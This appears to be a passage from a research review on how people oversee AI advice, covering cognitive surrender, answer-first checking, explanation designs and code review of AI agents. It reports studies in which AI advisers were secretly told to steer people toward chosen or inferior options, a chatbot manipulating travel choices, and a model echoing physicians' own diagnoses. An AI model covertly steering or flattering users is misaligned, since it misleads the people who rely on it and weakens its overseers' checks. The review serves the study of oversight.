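Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave introduced the term "cognitive surrender" in 2026 to describe people adopting an AI's answer and letting it override their own judgement. In their experiments they secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when people were paid for right answers. Because Shaw and Nave scored answers only as right or wrong, they could not see whether people would have preferred not to answer.

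*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) added the option to decline any question. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong, so that following the model's answers could not be a sensible way to save effort.

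In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, people earned a small bonus for a right answer, lost the same amount for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these stakes before every question.

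| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

When people had access to the AI, money made them consult it less often and answer more accurately, which fits the cost-benefit account, but it did little to restore their willingness to decline. The results were about the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. One experiment also measured confidence on a 100-point scale. With no money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

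These figures overstate how much harm a good model would do, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that failed on these questions, and several stronger models often answered them correctly. The participants had little to check the advice against, and the AI was nearly always wrong, so the experiments cannot be used to estimate a false override rate. They do show that people who don't know the answer stop holding back once they are given one. A review screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" would make this worse because reviewers could not record their doubt.

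### Experts who adopt the agent's preference

The errors discussed so far were in tasks with right answers, but much expert work consists of choices on which two competent people could reasonably differ. According to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter in such work. The post summarises a randomised trial in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*) tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what.

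The practitioners spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to assess whether an advisory programme raised productivity and then recommend expanding or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists four choices of method they faced: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to cover all member farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

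For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from participants told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's preference from one option to the other therefore changed the share of people choosing a given option by 72 percentage points.

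All the options were defensible, so the trial measured the agent's influence on people, not how often they caught errors. It doesn't show whether the same people would have accepted a bad method.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the agent had already shaped the analysis that led up to it. The coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure. If it holds up, an overseer who checks only the final decision will miss the agent's influence on the earlier choices that shape it.

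Participants' accounts left out much of this influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar experiment from before language models, in which experimenters changed the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the estate agents mostly denied it.

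This matters for any design that asks reviewers to write down a reason. A reviewer who has just read the AI's argument can repeat it, so a written reason doesn't necessarily show independent thought.

The trial has some weaknesses. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial used a single task with artificial data, and participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent was also told to take a side. Ordinary agents have preferences too, though. Without that instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same agent, their agreement may be weak evidence that the shared choice is good.

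The practitioners still had good reason to use the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Unless the analysts were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent, part of that gap may come from differences between them. Even if the gap were much smaller, deferring to the agent would usually seem worthwhile.

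People can find an AI adviser helpful even when it steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four ways of handling a decision, one of them designed to be the best, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Two of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and 20 on emotional ones. On the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called these two advisers helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. The participants were ordinary consumers, not trained reviewers, but their ratings would have given almost no warning that the advice was bad.

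Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask for the person's own view first. In 77% of decisions in their trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position, so participants usually had no view of their own to compare with it. Taking a position first gave only partial protection, since participants who had already chosen a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

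## Trials in which people answer before they see the AI's answer

In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, some practitioners chose to take a position before the agent stated its preference, and they may differ in other ways from those who waited. To measure the effect of answering first, researchers have to randomly assign some people to do it and compare them with others who see the AI's answer from the start. Several teams have done this since 2021. In the early trials, people who had to think first followed fewer wrong suggestions. Two trials with clinicians in 2026 found no overall benefit, and in one of them the people who answered first were less accurate than the others once the AI was wrong about everything.

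### The founding trial

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photographs of meals to online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots.

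The trial had three cognitive forcing designs. In the first, people made their choice unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds in front of a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Only the first design required people to answer before they saw the AI's answer. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Another condition had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

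The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: person made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: person chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first raised the share of the AI's errors they caught from about 36% to 52%, although in half of those cases they then made another wrong choice. On meals where the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than people who had thought first and then seen its advice.

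Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the meals. When the AI was right, the published averages imply that people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the plain displays and 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not report this comparison, and the five-point difference could be noise. But a loss of that size is enough to explain why overall accuracy did not change, because the AI was right on three meals out of four.

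The three forcing designs also did not differ reliably from one another. The trial therefore supports slowing people down, but it can't show that producing an answer works better than watching a progress message for half a minute.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The average ratings are weak evidence for this. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance, and people found the task no harder. Stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong.

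Participants also answered four questions on need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues split them into two halves by score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredients from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. The halves differed more on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. The higher-scoring half improved from 2% to 11%, while the lower-scoring half's rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. Only the higher-scoring half trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain ones.

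### People who keep their first answer

The order of judgements matters in public administration because many systems show officials the machine's assessment before they make their own. RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison service uses to predict whether inmates will reoffend, shows officials its assessment with buttons to validate or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The paper's two experiments are built around the same sequence.

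In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the opposite of what the statements suggested in the third. One group confirmed or modified the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other group gave their own judgement first. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before making their own judgement.

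Part of that advantage follows from the design, since advice that people have not yet seen cannot influence them. An organisation cares about the final decision, so it needs to know whether people keep a sound first judgement after they see the AI give a different answer. Earlier results were mixed. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who predicted first and then saw the algorithm's estimate were the most accurate, but the gain was marginal. In a similar experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found no difference between predicting before seeing the estimate and predicting after.

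In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-healthcare company Mars to read 40 X-rays of dogs, marking each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Some saw the AI's predictions alongside the image, while others recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing them. The AI, which Mars was considering for real use, made some mistakes.

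Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its predictions from the start, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed. They took about as long and found the AI less useful. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, keeping a first answer often meant rejecting good advice. Those who saw the predictions from the start were only marginally more accurate, because they also adopted the AI's errors. Answering first seems to have made radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI without making them much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

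When radiologists who had answered first disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion, even though a disagreement between two competent readers is a good reason to bring in a third. The form marked every finding "absent" by default, and about 93% of the findings were absent, so a radiologist could often "answer first" without changing the form. Only 19 people were split between the two arrangements, so a few unusual readers could have shifted the results.

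A study with planted errors found similar reluctance to revise. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos from one to five on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI's score and reasons for each item, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. Dong and colleagues had told them to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, but had not told them that 26 of the scores were deliberately wrong by at least two points.

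Raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that the AI had got about right. They recognised 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But they changed only 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right, so most of the AI's advice, whether good or bad, did not affect the final scores. Raters who always keep their first answer cannot benefit when the AI spots a mistake they missed. For example, one video on cell division put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, which all 12 raters accepted on first viewing but the AI flagged.

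On the items without planted errors, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of that drop may have come from scoring the same video twice. The 44% catch rate also can't show whether answering first helped, because no group saw the AI's scores first.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

AI systems in real use can deteriorate without warning, for instance when a hospital changes its equipment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 physicians with more experience. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers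 told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had scripted its recommendations to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation just before each recording played. The other half listened, gave a classification and rated their confidence before they saw the recommendation. They could replay the recording and change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to reject more of the AI's errors.

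The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. Together they got 81% right in the first block, compared with the AI's 90%, and 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the answer-first group had been before seeing the AI's recommendations.

In the last block, the answer-first group got 52% right and the group that saw the AI first got 65%. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the rates at which people caught the AI's errors. Performance across the blocks changed differently in the two groups, by more than chance would easily explain. The gap in the last block alone is less certain, because with 24 people in each group and a wide spread of scores, the 12.5-point difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. The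 trial is good evidence that answering first did not help and weaker evidence that it did harm.

The answer-first group's unaided accuracy did not fall as the experiment went on, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. This also partly addresses a concern about the last block, where Schlicker and colleagues deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. Participants heard and saw the same mismatched material before and after the recommendation, but their accuracy fell only after the AI disagreed with them.

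After the experiment, only three people in each group mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% of participants said they had noticed, slightly fewer in the answer-first group than in the other.

### Why people abandon a right answer

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the answer-first group, participants' confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although the answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth block. Participants may have put each disagreement down to their own mistake because the AI was advertised as 96% accurate.

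Given what they had been told, that was a sensible conclusion. Suppose a doctor is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the doctor is

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

This is above one half only if h is greater than a, so the doctor should keep their answer only if they are more accurate than the AI. The next table shows this calculation for an invented doctor who is right 80% of the time.

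| AI's accuracy | Cases on which they disagree | Doctor right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 22% | 14% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% |
| 60% | 44% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 100% |

A doctor who believes the AI's advertised accuracy should defer to it in almost every disagreement. By the second block, however, the AI's real accuracy had fallen to 60%, and the same doctor would have been right in nearly three out of four disagreements. Answering first gives doctors an independent opinion, but they would need feedback on the true diagnoses to learn how accurate the AI currently is, and participants received none.

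Participants could have used the rise in disagreements, shown in the middle column, as a clue. The invented doctor would expect to disagree with the advertised AI on about two recordings in ten, but would disagree on eight in ten by the end. However, someone who assumes that the AI is right will count each new disagreement as their own mistake. That would lower their confidence without changing their accuracy, as happened in the trial, although Schlicker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

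A hospital can notice the change more easily than a doctor working through a list. Answer-first checking records the doctor's and the AI's opinions on every case, so a computer could track how often they disagree and raise an alarm when that rate doubles. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers should monitor for malfunctions across many cases, because a physician under time pressure sees only a few.

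If the advertised accuracy matters, people should keep their own answers more often when it is lower. An earlier experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, fits this. People predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and its accuracy of 68%, and changed their answers in only a minority of cases. The task was different and the participants were not physicians, so the lower figure may not be the whole reason. Telling people that the AI makes mistakes may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with such a message and concludes that it limits how much people adopt an AI's biases.

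### When the AI is better than the clinician

The other physician trial of 2026 studied an AI that worked well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, the physicians listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps. Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and point out where the two differed.

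One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference works. They then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. This second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first | 82% |
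| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about two points for answering first to an advantage of about eight points for seeing the AI first. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

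Answering first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but this difference could also be due to chance. Six people in the answer-first group had not followed the instructions on every case. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. But Everett and colleagues chose that comparison after the trial, and dropping people from only one group weakens the randomisation. The extra minute and a half per case brought no measurable improvement in this trial.

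Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial provides no catch rate. The closest measure is how the answer-first group's scores for diagnosis and next steps changed after the physicians consulted the AI. Scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, which means that in about 8% of cases a physician's answer was worse after seeing the advice.

The AI alone also scored higher than the unaided physicians, a gap that Bansal and colleagues had taken care to avoid. A trial in which the AI is strong and makes few errors will tend to favour showing its answer first, even if that makes people worse at catching those errors.

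The answer-first group also received a less independent second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The instructions told the AI to disregard the physician's answer while forming its own, but language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). A physician who saw all three of their diagnoses in the AI's list might have taken this as independent confirmation, even though the AI was partly repeating their answer.

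This second problem is easy to avoid if the AI completes its analysis before anyone enters the physician's answer and the interface hides that analysis until the physician has committed to one. Everett and colleagues' comparison of the two orders might have come out differently with that change, so it is a poor guide to answer-first checking when the physician and the AI work independently.

### Why the trials disagree

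The trials used different tasks and participants, and their AIs made different numbers of errors.

| | Participants and task | AI's errors | Result of answering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 online workers, meals | 25% of items | Fewer errors followed, pooled with two other forcing designs; no overall gain |
| Agudo and colleagues | 150 laypeople, guilt | One case in three | More accurate judgements when the AI was wrong |
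| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists, X-rays | The AI's own | Less agreement with right and wrong predictions |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and students, heart sounds | 10% rising to 100% | No overall gain; lower accuracy in the last block |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians, written cases | The AI's own | No clear overall difference; lower scores on diagnosis and next steps |

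Some of these results could arise because answering first makes people hold on to their own opinions, which would help when the AI is wrong and hurt when it is right. Buçinca and colleagues and Agudo and colleagues found benefits on items where the AI was wrong, while Everett and colleagues scored every case, and their AI was usually better than the physician. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a related tendency in psychologists, who trusted and accepted an AI's triage advice more when it matched their own judgement.

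The heart-sound trial doesn't fit this account. Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so people who kept their opinions should have done well, but participants gave theirs up instead. This was probably partly because they were unsure of their own answers. Agudo and colleagues' participants had seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion, whereas a faint murmur is much harder to be sure about. Nearly half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants had no professional experience, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as middling. But participants with more experience were no better at resisting the AI, so inexperience alone can't explain the result.

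*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, who also gained less in Buçinca and colleagues' trial.

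Extra effort added no clear benefit in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment either. In it, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. They followed 72% of its slanted recommendations when they had no warning and 54% when a separate program warned them as the manipulation happened. When the program also made them write a response to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not reliably different from either figure. They wrote this response after the chatbot had made its case, so the result bears more on forced reflection than on answering first.

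The comparison groups also differed in how much work they had to do. Schlicker and colleagues played every recording to both groups, and everyone had to classify it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI first still had to write out their diagnoses, evidence and next steps. Neither comparison group could approve the AI's answer with a click, so both trials mainly compared two orders of doing the work, rather than active checking with passive review. But people using Buçinca and colleagues' plain displays could take the AI's top suggestion without studying the photograph, and in that study forcing did reduce overreliance. If answering first works mainly by making people examine the case for themselves, it should help most in systems like RisCanvi, where an official can validate an assessment without making their own.

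## Trials in which people complete, question or test the AI's reasoning

A checker who answers before seeing the AI's answer may notice that the two differ and choose one without examining the AI's reasoning. Reconstruction and testing are meant to help people find where the AI went wrong. Researchers have left gaps in the AI's explanations, turned its reasons into questions, asked people what its plans assume, and withheld its verdict so that people had to weigh the evidence themselves. Some of these designs helped people reject wrong answers, but a complete explanation worked better than one with a gap.

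### An explanation with a piece missing

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately incomplete explanations, meant to make people think about the missing part. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, which was sometimes wrong and came with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

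In both studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none. They accepted fewer still with a full explanation.

The cost-benefit account of overreliance is a likely explanation. In an invented example, a network has two routes from A to D. The route through B has links of 4 and 5, and the route through C has links of 3 and 4. The AI recommends the route through B because it has misread the last link of the other route as 7. A full explanation gives both sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 7 = 10, and a reader can compare the 7 with the 4 on the map. A partial explanation might give only the first sum. Readers could still find the mistake by working out the second sum themselves, but that takes more effort, and the partial explanation doesn't require them to do it.

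This counts somewhat against reconstruction, because it is the closest anyone has come to comparing people who complete an explanation with people who read all of it. But it may not apply to every task, since both tasks let people check the full explanation against something in front of them, either the network or the original sentence. If a full explanation is convincing but hard to verify, such as an agent's account of how thoroughly it searched, it could work less well than one with a gap.

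People with a high need for cognition also benefited more from the explanations. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) describes such differences as a challenge for any design that relies on prompting people to reason for themselves.

### Reasons turned into questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some had no help, some read the AI's explanation, and some read a question from the AI based on the same kind of information. The group that read questions was better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

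Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, reproduces an example in which an AI questions a statement. The statement was that government action cannot achieve equality of opportunity, because a British equality bill from 2010 was eventually repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed.

That question points out the faulty inference, so the reader only has to answer "no". The AI in this experiment was also always correct, so the results show how well people find flaws in a statement with reliable help, but not how often they would catch the AI's own errors.

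The difference matters because an AI that has made a mistake usually can't locate it. For ChatGPT's function from the first section, asking whether a list made from an unordered set is still sorted would lead most programmers to the fault, but whoever wrote that question would already have found it. An AI that had missed the fault might ask whether removing duplicates from a sorted list leaves it sorted, which invites the wrong conclusion. Microsoft suggests that questions could reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

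### Asking what a plan assumes

Standard questions avoid this difficulty because they don't require the AI to locate its own mistake. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried two such questions on AI-written plans, the lists of steps that many AI systems now show before or alongside their work.

The experiment had 214 online participants and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan of four or six steps and a draft that followed it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced both in advance. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. One had an illogical step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, did the exercise for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers then scored whether the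 feedback identified the error, or correctly found none.

| Group | People | Exercise before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Select at least one step and identify what the AI assumed there |
| What-if | 50 | Select the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Do the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise |

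The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most. This was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance. In the simple comparisons, neither exercise did clearly better than clicking "Proceed". These comparisons show only that the assumptions exercise did better than the what-if exercise, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it reduced overreliance most effectively.

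Their more elaborate analysis, which adjusts for the task and for participants' traits, contradicts the raw averages, which put the assumptions group ahead of the control group and show people doing better on sound plans than on faulty ones. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had about half the control group's odds of writing accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45), and people did better on faulty plans. One possible explanation is that the statistical model predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, which would reverse both results. If so, the assumptions exercise did beat the control, but otherwise it did harm. The trial can't support a recommendation until someone settles which is true.

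The group sizes raise another doubt. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation and attribute the unequal numbers to dropout. Since 60 people finished in the control group, at least 14 must have dropped out of the assumptions group. If the least patient reviewers left, those who remained would look better than a typical group.

Participants in the assumptions group also had to produce very little. They could choose from options written by GPT-4o instead of writing their own answer, and no choice counted as wrong. Each prompt concerned a step already in the plan, so it gave little help in noticing a missing step.

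Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a prompt could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led them back to a particular step, where they realised that the AI was relying on information that was not in the source document. Before seeing any prompt, five of the 12 had concentrated on the draft, and three had consulted the plan only occasionally. The exercises made people look at steps they had skipped, and many also went back to the source.

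In the main experiment, people rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, though the combination had no clear advantage in accuracy. Letting people change the plan may be more useful than asking them to comment on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI's work was easier to verify and correct when a data analysis was split into subgoals and assumptions that people could edit.

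### Evidence without a verdict

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that a decision aid need not recommend anything. It can rule out unlikely options and then supply evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine. A doctor might learn that diseases A and C are the most likely and ask for the evidence against A. Miller calls this evaluative AI. The person has no recommendation to approve, so they have to make the decision themselves.

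*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. The AI's prediction was wrong for half the houses.

The system measured how strongly each feature supported a price band with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

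weight of evidence = log [P(feature | band) / P(feature | other bands)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 15% of the rest. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is positive, so excellent construction counts as evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm and counts as evidence against a high price.

| What people saw | Disagreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction |
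|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence on it | 26% | 18% |
| The evidence on the prediction, with the prediction hidden | 46% | 41% |
| The evidence on all three price bands, with the prediction hidden | 47% | 24% |

Hiding the prediction made people disagree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Also showing the evidence on the other price bands removed most of the extra disagreement with right predictions. Signal-detection sensitivity (see the first section), estimated from the averages, was about 0.3 when the prediction was shown, 0.1 when people saw only the evidence on the hidden prediction, and 0.6 when they saw the evidence on all three bands. Being able to compare the options therefore seems to have made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, not just more likely to disagree. These people took no longer than the others, about 18 minutes for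 the whole session.

This result is limited as evidence about oversight for two reasons. People who never saw the AI's prediction could not defer to it, so their "disagreement" means only that they chose a different price band. The AI was also wrong unusually often. If these rates held for a better AI and every caught error led to a right answer, showing the evidence on all three bands would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects one wrong band can choose the other wrong one.

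Withholding the verdict also does not correct misleading evidence. One house was high-priced, but the evidence pointed firmly to a medium price. Le and colleagues asked a separate set of participants to explain their choices, and all of them chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a more discouraging result with 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 characteristics of four individuals, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for better estimates. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, they had to click a button to see the evidence for or against.

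Kornowicz scored the estimates by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Help provided | Average error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

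The differences in error could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that evidence on request helped, and people who had it took longer than people with no help. About 63% of those who could request evidence opened it in every round. When participants later described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the individual's characteristics on average, while those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

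Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates each, and the AI was not much better than they were, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. In their version, Le and colleagues showed some evidence on the screen from the start. The contrast suggests that giving people material to reason with is not enough if they have to look for it.

### Tests that pass and tests that expose the fault

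Writing a test gives the overseer evidence independent of the AI's own account of its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked code from an AI agent. Each person used the agent to build six functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one function, visibly broken for another and had a hidden defect in the third.

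A silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

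The Billing task shows why a person can check and still miss the fault. The function had to total each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's defective version left out refunds too, instead of subtracting them. The amounts below are invented.

| Test input | Correct total | Defective code's total |
|---|---|---|
| £50 approved | £50 | £50 |
| £50 approved, £20 cancelled | £50 | £50 |
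| £50 approved, £50 refunded | £0 | £50 |

A test with only a £50 charge is generic, showing that the function runs and can add up a simple bill. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought because it checks a real requirement, but the code handles cancellations correctly. Only the refund test is diagnostic, meaning that correct and defective code give different results. Even then, someone who has not worked out that the total should be zero may see £50 and not notice the error.

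Asking the agent to "check the code" is usually generic too. One participant asked the agent to write tests and then ran them, which helps only if the person knows what the tests cover. Another noticed that the supplied example did not include the same tag in both capitals and lower case, tested that requirement and found the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each of the 71 defects.

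| Stage reached | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

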